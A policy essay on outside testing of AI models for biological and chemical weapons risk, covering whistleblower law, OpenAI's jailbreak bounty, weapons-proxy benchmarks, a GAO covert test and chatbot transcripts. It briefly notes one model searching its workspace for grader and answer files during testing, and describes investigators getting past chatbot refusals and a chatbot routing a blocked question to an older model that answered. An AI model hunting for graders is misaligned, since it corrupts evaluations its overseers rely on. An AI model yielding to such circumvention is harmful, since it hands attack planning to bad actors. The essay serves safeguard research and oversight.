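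This is a serious gap, because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation either, even if they only help with a government investigation. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but a professor who tests a chatbot from home in the evening is much less likely to succeed.

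SB 53 therefore doesn't stop a company from putting a clause in Relman's contract that it couldn't put in its own biologist's. Federal trade-secret law gives contractors some protection when they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official, but a developer whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer may not have broken any law. A tester's most practical option is to convince a covered employee that the danger is real, so that she can report it herself if she is willing to risk her job.

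Even employees have limited protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes public, however urgent the danger. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken any law.

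The law also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. AI companies often say that the information in alarming answers is available elsewhere, so a whistleblower would need to know the scientific literature well enough to respond. Relman could probably do so better than most of the employees the law protects.

SB 53's rules on what companies publish give outside testers some indirect help. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule if it wrote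 that its experts were satisfied when it knew an outside expert thought its safeguards inadequate. The expert would be the first to notice, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she reported it.

The public will learn little from any of these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give lawmakers an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters (2025) concluded that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility.

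### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounty offers a reward for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden biology questions. The company wrote the questions and has not published them.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
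| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts, and smaller sums at the company's discretion for partial success. The company repeated these terms for GPT-5. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme that takes applications at any time. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the company said it would tell participants about later changes in scope. It has since released the GPT-6 models, so the public doesn't know which models the programme now covers, though participants may.

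OpenAI invites people with experience in AI red-teaming, computer security, or chemical and biological risk, so a hacker with no laboratory experience can take part. For the second round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The 2026 form asks for a name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI also invites people from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", but it doesn't explain how someone gets onto the list. OpenAI was advertising for a biosafety specialist to review applications and invite known experts. The specialist would also lead the final biological review of each eligible entry before OpenAI paid an award, considering how severe and how new the weakness was.

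None of the announcements mentions a background check, though OpenAI may do one anyway. Light vetting is easier to defend here than for testers who get a model with its safeguards removed, because the bounty has covered products already on sale and a dishonest applicant would gain little access that she couldn't buy. She would still get the bounty's questions, and a good excuse for asking about dangerous biology if OpenAI's monitoring flagged her account.

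According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the confidentiality agreement covers "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications". The two rounds in 2025 had the same terms. A participant who followed them couldn't have given even Relman's guarded interview, because describing what the chatbot wrote would have broken the agreement. A participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected her entry also can't publish the company's reply, because the agreement covers communications.

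OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results, including how many people have applied, how many it accepted, whether anyone has won the full reward, or how long it took to fix what they found. It might have doubled the reward because nobody had won it, or because several people had and it wanted more entries. The GPT-5 round began in September 2025, around the time OpenAI reportedly lowered that model's risk rating, but outsiders can't tell whether the entries supported that decision.

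The company does publish results from other outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, describes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI also reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met its severity criteria.

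These figures show that the model still answered about one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse, but not how to get such an answer. OpenAI could likewise publish the number of bounty entries and winners for each model. The section on jailbreak testing doesn't mention the bounty.

The bounty also can't replace a tester like Relman, because it rewards people for getting past safeguards on questions that OpenAI has already chosen. Other important findings wouldn't fit its rules, such as an expert noticing that a chatbot was adding dangerous ideas of its own, or judging that the company had drawn the line between safe and unsafe biology in the wrong place.

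### Andrew Weber's review for Anthropic

Some outside experts comment publicly on what a company has shown them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on eight months of misuse of its models and let at least two experts, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, review it beforehand. Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. Monarez, a microbiologist, briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

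Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes several cases in the report of scientists using Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, and Anthropic could tell that a military research institute was going to do the work. The company banned the accounts but withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it couldn't be sure what the scientists intended.

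Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether the research was meant for weapons. Weber's long experience of foreign weapons programmes may have justified his confidence, but readers couldn't check it without the names. He also called for limiting AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers, which would restrict what Anthropic can sell.

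Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing reviewers who would go further than its own staff, but it had little reason to want Weber quiet. It was about to publish the report anyway, and the report showed the company catching people who misused its product, whereas Relman was criticising the product itself. Rocco Casagrande is a better precedent for testers, because he spoke frankly to the Senate even though Anthropic had paid his firm.

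### Should testers be free to speak?

The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra could see which stage of OpenAI's safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI also shared its scenarios for biological attacks with a few trusted outsiders but did not make the scenarios public. If testers could publish whatever they liked, companies would probably withdraw this kind of access, and the tests would find fewer problems.

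Fixes for AI models also take longer to become reliable than fixes for ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details, by which time most users can install a correction. A correction to an AI model may block one wording of a request but miss another. The New York Times found that companies often leave older versions available after they tighten the safeguards on a new one. A jailbreak can therefore stay useful to an attacker long after the company has issued a fix.

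These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and methods secret, perhaps permanently, but much weaker reasons to hide which company an expert worked for or whether she was satisfied with its response. Testers can fairly argue that they are the only outsiders who have seen the problem. If the company decides that its fix is good enough, they have nobody to appeal to, and their silence can look like approval. For example, a company can mention in its safety report that outside biologists tested the model, while a biologist who told the company it was unsafe can't disclose that she did.

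Few experts are likely to test the limits of their contracts, because individual testers, like contracting firms, can lose future work even if the company never sues them.

A better contract would let the tester report a danger in confidence to a government body at any time, without asking the company first. Perhaps 90 days after the model's release, it would also let her name the company and say whether she thought the safeguards were adequate. The details would stay secret. Naming the product might attract a few more attackers, but they can already try every popular chatbot themselves. The tester might also be wrong, particularly if she saw only part of the company's defences. The company could then reply in public, as Google did to the scientist in the Midwest.

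Companies could offer these terms without waiting for a new law. California could help by restoring the contractor protection it removed from SB 53, at least for people developers hire to assess catastrophic risk. Companies might object that these people often also work for competitors. But the reports would go in confidence to the attorney general or a federal authority, so competitors would have no right to see them.

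## Writing expert knowledge into test questions: WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and DualChem

OpenAI has not published the questions in its biology bounty, and Gryphon left its questions out of its statement to the Senate. Both had good reason, because a set of test questions is an information hazard even before any model answers it. Specialists have put what they consider decisive into one file, usually with the correct answers.

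Even a question on a harmless topic can reveal a lot. Suppose a test asks why the pH of a Tris buffer rises overnight in a cold room. The question alone teaches a beginner that this can happen. The correct option gives the cause, and the wrong ones identify plausible explanations that would waste a week. Several hundred such questions would make a useful short course for a new student, and a similar set about a weapon would help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search many thousands of papers without knowing which points mattered.

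Storing the questions without their answers gives less protection than it once did. Current models can answer about half the questions in some of the best-known sets, so someone who stole the questions could get many of the answers from a chatbot, but wouldn't know which ones were correct.

### Who wrote the questions and who can see them

Anyone can download the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they released it because developers' private tests were holding back research on safeguards. Their team included Kevin Esvelt, who had prepared the test tubes for the White House meeting in 2023.

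The Virology Capabilities Test followed in 2025. A team mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built it to measure how well models solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. The 57 virologists who helped develop it based many questions on difficulties in their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The test's makers share it only under restrictions.

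Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers and governments, announced DualChem in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement with CAISSI. Government specialists helped decide what the test should cover. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

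| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test | DualChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Academics and technical consultants | Virologists | Chemists, most with advanced degrees |
| Questions | 3,668 | 322 at first, 279 in the version of July 2026 | 600 |
| Type | Four options, one correct | Four to ten statements, of which the model must pick all the correct ones; many need an image | Realistic laboratory questions that could serve honest or harmful work |
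| Who can see them | Anyone | People and companies its makers approve | Scale AI and presumably CAISSI |

Li and colleagues first counted 4,157 questions in WMDP, but the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team removed some of the hacking questions in April 2024, which probably explains part of the difference.

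Subject experts who had not worked on weapons seem to have written all three question sets, although some of the government specialists who advised on DualChem may have done weapons work.

### Asking about the knowledge next door

Li and colleagues wanted to publish a test of dangerous knowledge without revealing any of that knowledge. They divided each subject into knowledge that everyone should have, knowledge that leads towards a weapon, and the weapons knowledge itself. They took their questions from the middle group. A question could cover something an attacker would learn first, a closely related subject, or one component of a larger task. They assumed that a model that knows little of the middle group probably knows little about weapons either.

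To avoid publishing anything too dangerous, the team then asked experts to flag questions they considered sensitive and immediately dropped every question they flagged. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked each question, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. Experts could flag a question without writing down what was wrong with it, which suits former weapons workers because their explanations might reveal a secret.

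*The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, left 122 biology questions out of its public set because the team judged them too sensitive to release, even though the question writers had tried to avoid sensitive material. Li and colleagues kept the 122 as a private test to compare with the public set. The two models they tried scored about the same on both.

This is useful but limited evidence that the stand-ins work. A score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, and the models were small ones from the early days of the field. The comparison shows only that scores on one multiple-choice test predict scores on another, not that either predicts what a person could do with the model's help.

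During the review, the team made the public set safer by removing the 122 most sensitive questions, but this also created a second file containing only those questions. A thief would much rather have that file than the thousands of questions anyone can download, so the rules for storing it matter more than anything the team did to the public version.

Besides using secrecy, the Virology Capabilities Test limits what its questions cover. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it includes laboratory methods that could have harmful uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio has since made the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which comes closer to hazardous material. It covers laboratory work with viruses and other pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons.

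Sehwag writes that evaluators with doctorates reviewed each DualChem question before Scale AI included it, but doesn't describe a separate check on whether a question would help an attacker. Keeping the questions secret makes such a check less urgent but doesn't replace it, because someone could still steal them. DualChem may need the check less than most tests do if its typical question resembles the one Sehwag gave FedScoop, which was roughly how to synthesize a protein. A student could ask that, and the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

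### What models and people score

A model that guesses gets 25% on WMDP. In 2024 the small open model Zephyr-7B scored 64% on the biology questions and the larger Yi-34B scored 75%. Li and colleagues didn't compare these scores with those of human experts, because their main purpose was to test "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose selected knowledge. Their method cut both models' biology scores to about 31% and left the models' general knowledge almost intact, but it also removed some introductory virology that a student might need.

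Li and colleagues warn that the test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a series of steps.

The virology test is much harder to pass by guessing. A model gets a point only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With seven statements there are 127 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. This rule also explains why virologists scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image. An expert who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only 21% of the time. With 91% accuracy per statement, the expert will get it right 52% of the time.

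Beam scored exactly that, 52%, in November 2026. Reflection, which makes Beam, ran 13 models with downloadable weights on four of SecureBio's tests. For three of the tests, SecureBio gives a reference score higher than its typical expert's score. On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their fields.

| Test | Questions used | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
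|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 open models beat the expert reference on human pathogens. The best closed models are generally some months ahead of open ones, so they would probably do at least as well. Open models are also a concern because anyone can download them and run them on a private computer, where no company's classifier will flag the conversation.

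High scores on these tests don't mean a beginner could use the models to make a weapon. Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the virology questions, 52% and 50.5%. In Reflection's small trial, novices spent five hours using one or the other to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, so the gap between the two groups' average scores depends almost entirely on that participant.

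Both models therefore beat virologists on a written test, but most novices who used them had no success. This is probably because the test supplies the hardest part. The virologist who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, described it and listed the possible answers, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a good reply. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, and novices with more time or several models might do better. But the trial suggests that a test score should not be treated as a measure of uplift.

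DualChem comes closer to measuring uplift because Scale AI also tested people with and without a model's help. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with help. More than 30 models averaged about 50% alone, and the best reached about 67%. Unless the participants were using one of the weaker models, they added little to its answers and may have made some worse. The human baseline is also easier to beat than the virology one, because the participants were graduates rather than practising specialists.

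Scale AI also checked whether models identified questions with possible harmful uses. The models often did, but answered anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The writers chose questions that honest chemists ask, so a model can reasonably answer most of them, and one that refused all 600 would be useless in a laboratory. The models' ratings of how dangerous each question was matched the experts' ratings only weakly, which is worrying because a developer that relies on a model's ratings to decide when it should refuse can expect it to block some harmless chemists and help some dangerous ones.

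### From first draft to deletion

No AI company appears to have published a full set of rules for handling its weapons tests. Such rules would naturally go in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. In the scheme they used, "containment" means security that keeps the model from being stolen or from copying itself out. It doesn't cover the test questions, which would be far easier to steal.

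Published documents do cover many of the separate steps, but often for a single project or for a company's staff in general.

| Measure | Published example | Status for weapons tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting material by danger | The WMDP team sorted knowledge into three levels and took out sensitive questions | Documented |
| Splitting it up | Anthropic divided one trial among three outside companies | Documented for single projects; no general rule |
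| Separate storage | NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment | Documented for nuclear work; otherwise only recommended |
| Access logs | Anthropic says it uses access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Documented for the company in general; only recommended for test files |
| Keeping tests out of training data | Scale AI holds back the DualChem questions | Documented |
| Redacting public reports | The Frontier Model Forum has specialists review nuclear material before release | Documented; California law also requires developers to explain what they removed |
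| Ending a leaver's access | OpenAI requires staff to return hardware and the data on it | Documented for staff in general; same-day loss of access to unrestricted models is only recommended |
| Deletion | None found | Only recommended |

Outsiders must take even the documented measures partly on trust. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's practices may not match its written commitments, and outsiders have few ways to check.

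Projects aren't always split up for secrecy. Anthropic may have used three companies simply because one was good at finding participants and another at marking plans. Nemesys's marking scheme for Reflection's trial listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain, but deliberately left out several key ones so that anyone who stole the scheme would have an incomplete guide. This makes the marking less reliable, since a plan isn't marked down for missing those items. That hardly mattered in a trial where most participants scored zero, but it would matter a great deal with a stronger model, because the missing items might separate a plan that would work from one that only looks complete.

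Test designers also need to keep marking schemes from the models they test. When Reflection gave models some biology tasks to complete with software tools, Beam searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found nothing useful. For World-Class Biology, which has free-text answers, Reflection withheld both the reference explanation and the marking scheme from the model being tested.

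Running a test makes more copies of it. Scale AI put its secret questions to more than 30 models, and unless it ran all of them on its own machines, the questions passed through other companies' servers. Commercial terms usually bar those companies from training on the questions, but their systems may store them for a time. A classifier is also quite likely to flag questions about dangerous chemistry, and a safety team may then read them.

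Automatic marking adds another, more sensitive copy, because the grading model needs the marking scheme. Developers still have a good reason to want it. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that relying on human experts is often costly. Reflection graded with three models whose weights can be downloaded. A company can run such models on a computer with no outside connection, so the marking scheme can stay on its premises. For the most sensitive tests, this is worth a small loss in marking quality.

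Reflection's report has sections on "decontamination", the usual term for removing test questions from training data. This is harder when the test is secret, because a developer can't search its data for questions it doesn't have, and giving every developer a copy would defeat the purpose of restricting the test. Test writers can get round this by placing a canary string, a long random code, in every file. A developer can then discard any document that contains the code without seeing the questions. This fails if someone copies a question without the code.

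Deletion is the step with the least published guidance. Developers need a test's questions for as long as they use the test, and California's five-year rule requires keeping the full versions of redacted safety reports, but not everything has to be kept. Rejected questions, answers from a model with its safeguards off and an expert's corrections are of little further use once the team has agreed on a score. A company could set a deletion date for each of these when it plans the test, and require a written reason for any extension.

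A departing specialist may also have access that her employer didn't grant. If she used an account with SecureBio or a government partner to reach a restricted test, returning her laptop won't close that account. The company has to tell the partner that she has left, and the partner has to close the account.

### Secret tests, public tests and who can check them

Public tests become less informative over time. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions and not the subject. A high score on WMDP could now reflect either knowledge of virology or training on the test's questions.

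The set is still useful for research on unlearning, where a team compares the same model before and after unlearning. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used it to compare a new method with the one Li and colleagues had proposed. One of the two models tested was Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had also tested in 2024. This work doesn't require a secret test, and a public one lets other researchers repeat it, but the set would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a new leading model.

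Memorisation probably doesn't explain why models beat experts on SecureBio's tests. The molecular biology questions date from August 2025 and the human pathogen questions from July 2026. If leaked questions were the reason, models should have a larger lead on the older set, which has had more time to spread. But Beam's lead over the expert reference was 15.5 points on the older set and 30 on the newer one. The tests differ in subject and difficulty, so this is only weak evidence.

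Secret tests stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check the quality of the questions. An error in the answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly, and a high score on difficult questions means little if they are irrelevant to weapons. Readers of DualChem's results have to trust Scale AI, which wrote the test, ran it, announced the findings and told FedScoop that it could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields the government cares about. The company may have done excellent work, but it would be better if someone else could confirm it.

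Developers also leave out details they could safely publish. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared companies' reports with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none fully met it. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the number of questions, the qualifications of their writers or the way a human comparison group was chosen.

An outside expert could judge a test from a sample of its questions. Suppose 5% of DualChem's answers are wrong. A chemist who checked 50 questions chosen at random, a twelfth of the set, would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. She would have to work on Scale's premises or CAISSI's, and publish only the number of mistakes she found.

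Test writers could also combine public and private questions, as Li and colleagues did almost by accident. They had thousands of public questions and 122 private ones of similar difficulty, and in 2024 models scored about the same on both. If a new model scored 90% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones, it would most likely have memorised the public set. SecureBio and Scale AI could create the same check by releasing their least hazardous questions and keeping the rest private. Other scientists could then judge how well the questions were written, and comparing scores would show when the public ones had stopped being useful.

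## Does a weapons background make a better tester? The US audit office's 2026 test and other evidence

In April 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, obtained plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They worked covertly, so no developer chose the testers, set the threshold or wrote the summary. They consulted specialists after obtaining the plans, so the test helps show when a weapons background matters.

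### What GAO asked for

GAO tested two scenarios, neither involving CBRN weapons. *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary GAO released in November, describes one as a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other as an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO chose the scenarios after talking with experts, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and hasn't disclosed which chatbot produced which plan. Both chatbots in the bomb scenario suggested putting the device in a vehicle. In the grid scenario, one suggested a drone and the other firearms. All four named specific targets, and each produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

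GAO's summary doesn't describe the investigators' training. Kevin Walsh, who presented the findings, directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity. GAO has long experience of undercover work. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and obtained a real licence to buy radioactive material, which took skill at deception and paperwork but no knowledge of how to build a dirty bomb. The chatbot test seems to have been similar. All four platforms at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, and the investigators got past this with what GAO calls common techniques.

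One company later sorted the more than 300 prompts that GAO had sent its chatbot. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), company officials said that the chatbot had given harmless answers to a third, refused a third, and responded to the remaining third by steering the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but the investigators still got what they wanted.

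Those thirds are rounded, and three answers are only 1% of 300, so a few dangerous answers could be hidden by the rounding. Part of the plan may also have come from ordinary answers about travel, shops and public events, which a company that labels each question separately would count as harmless. Specialists could help design safeguards that check the whole sequence of questions, even though GAO apparently got round the existing safeguards without specialists.

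### What the bomb squad commander could judge

GAO did need help to judge whether the plans would work. It consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Without their confirmation, the companies could have dismissed the plans as nonsense.

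However, GAO's standard, "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", was much lower than Amazon's, which required that a non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon. A beginner might also be unable to build a bomb that would go off if the commander built it, because an expert who reads incomplete instructions may fill in the missing step without noticing. The commander presumably also knew that he was reading a chatbot's bomb plan for a government investigation, which might make anyone reluctant to call it harmless, whereas Amazon's experts marked their plans blind.

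The investigators checked the rest of the plans by visiting the places the chatbots had suggested. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that they found roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that would hide the targets in another. A visitor without a weapons background could see the walls, but an explosives expert who only read the plan would have missed them. An attacker who visited the site would also notice them and could change the plan.

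GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure this claimed uplift, GAO would have needed a second team to plan the same attacks with only a search engine, but it doesn't describe one in its summary.

GAO tested each of the four platforms only once and succeeded every time. If such attempts worked only half the time, the chance of four successes would have been one in 16, so people with the investigators' skills can probably do this quite often. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the study and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, went further, saying that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO warned that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators may be better at deceiving chatbots than most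 terrorists are.

The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the spring. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but told GAO it couldn't verify the findings. GAO left the prompts and recipes out of the public version. It gave its findings to companies that asked, according to ABC News, though perhaps not in enough detail for Anthropic to repeat the test.

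Asking specialists only at the end works well for catching false alarms, but it can't catch dangers that the first team missed. The commander could judge only what the investigators brought him. If a chatbot had solved a difficult problem in a dull answer, they might not have thought it worth showing him. This matters more in virology, where few people would recognise the important answer, than for home-made bombs, since most people know roughly what a bomb plan looks like.

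### The transcripts that scientists gave to The New York Times

In biology, specialists have asked the questions as well as judged the answers. Kevin Esvelt and other scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times. Esvelt sometimes invents a role, but often he plays a version of himself, a scientist exploring the details of virology. That role is hard for a hacker to copy, because someone who doesn't know virology soon runs out of sensible follow-up questions.

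The newspaper asked the companies about the conversations and showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. The table gives four of the cases, including one from the anonymous scientist in the Midwest.

| What the chatbot produced | A scientist's view | The company's view |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT modelled how pollen released at high altitude would spread over a city | Jens Kuhn: such details could help skilled biologists refine an attack | OpenAI: it doesn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm |
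| Gemini listed five threats to the cattle industry and estimated the damage from each | Esvelt: companies should keep much more biology for approved users | Google: its biologists found the information public and not harmful |
| Claude proposed a new toxin to sterilise rodents | Esvelt: a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily | Anthropic: plausible text is far from what someone would need to act |
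| Google's Deep Research wrote 8,000 words on making a virus that once caused a pandemic | The Midwestern scientist: partly wrong, but still a significant help to an attacker | Google: its newest models would no longer answer |

The two sides disagree more about what makes an answer dangerous than about the biology. Google's biologists saw less reason to worry because the information was already public. GAO also found that the chatbots it tested had supplied nothing new, but it saw danger in how quickly they had assembled the information. GAO has the better argument, because putting scattered facts in the right order is a large part of what an expert does. But speed matters only if the result is correct, and Anthropic is right that a convincing recipe for a toxin isn't evidence that the toxin would work. Nobody appears to have made the toxin, and it would be wrong to do so just to settle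 the argument.

One of Esvelt's warnings shows how specialists and other testers can complement each other. He said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper's journalists asked about the microbe involved, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older version of the model. It then described the conditions in which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company deliberately switches people to older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information.

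Anthropic needed a biologist to tell it which microbe mattered. Esvelt told the newspaper that companies can't fix a problem if no expert warns them about it, which is true of that discovery. But journalists could find the gap in the fix without an expert, because they only had to accept the offer on the screen.

### Growing an agent and turning it into a weapon

Kuhn, whom the newspaper describes as a bioweapons expert, once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States. He said the main problem for experienced attackers is often "not necessarily making the virus but turning it into a weapon". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York and formerly at a Defense Department laboratory, stressed how hard it is to make a virus at all. He compared it to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together, which he doubted an amateur could do.

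Palacios and Kuhn don't contradict each other, because Palacios was talking about amateurs and Kuhn about experienced people, and Palacios said that experienced people with AI worried him too. Even if they did disagree, a difference between a weapons background and a virus background wouldn't explain much, since both men have worked in high-security or military laboratories.

Kuhn's knowledge probably explains why he noticed the pollen calculation. ChatGPT had first refused to model the spread of biological material, including pollen, and then did it anyway. A meteorologist could check the wind in such a model, but a virologist who grows viruses in flasks would not necessarily know whether pollen is a useful guide to how a living germ behaves. People who have studied how dangerous agents behave outside the laboratory would know, and a company should ask them before it decides that the answer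 is harmless. OpenAI may have done so, but its spokesperson mentioned only that the company works closely with biologists and the government.

Employment explains the wider dispute better than experience with weapons does. All three companies concluded that the conversations didn't contain enough to let someone cause harm, while the scientists who supplied them found them alarming. Esvelt is a partial exception because he has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but he also has a reputation for dire warnings. The outside reviewers should have settled the disagreement. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", but the newspaper didn't tally how all seven reviewers judged each conversation.

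A fairer test would remove the chatbots' names and mix the real transcripts with others that a specialist had made subtly useless. Two panels would then score the whole set, one of people who grow pathogens and one of people who have studied their use as weapons. If experience with weapons helps, the weapons panel should be better than the other at spotting useless plans for spreading an agent, but no better at spotting useless laboratory procedures.

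### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

Palacios's watch is an argument about tacit knowledge. The best-known evidence for the importance of such knowledge comes from laser research rather than weapons work. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that nobody succeeded from published papers alone. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and some failed even with that contact.

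Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on her interviews with former weapons scientists. The Soviet Union's new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received written instructions from an older military site, but it still had to bring in experienced people from the older sites and needed several years to make the weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody.

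Interviews with veterans are good evidence of what went wrong in their own programmes but weaker evidence about the present. The veterans worked with the methods of the 1970s and 1980s, and secrecy often kept Soviet scientists from learning what colleagues in the next building knew. Veterans may also overrate skills that took them years to learn. Today people can buy synthetic DNA online and pay private laboratories to do parts of the work, as The New York Times points out, and a chatbot can help to organise it.

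Brent and McKelvey challenged the argument at the end of 2025. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They drew up a list of what makes a technical project succeed, based on this case and on past attempts to write down every step in producing contagious viruses. They argue that a language model can put these elements into words. If so, much of what people call tacit knowledge could have been written down, but nobody had bothered to do it.

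They then asked three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude from this that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

The Norwegian is a good counterexample to the claim that amateurs can't do difficult chemistry, but a poor guide to virology. Explosives are more forgiving than living cells, which can die overnight for reasons a beginner can't see. Aum Shinrikyo's record is consistent with this, since the cult failed with biology but later killed people with a nerve agent. The Norwegian is also only one success, and a fair estimate of amateurs' chances would have to include the would-be bombers who gave up or blew themselves up.

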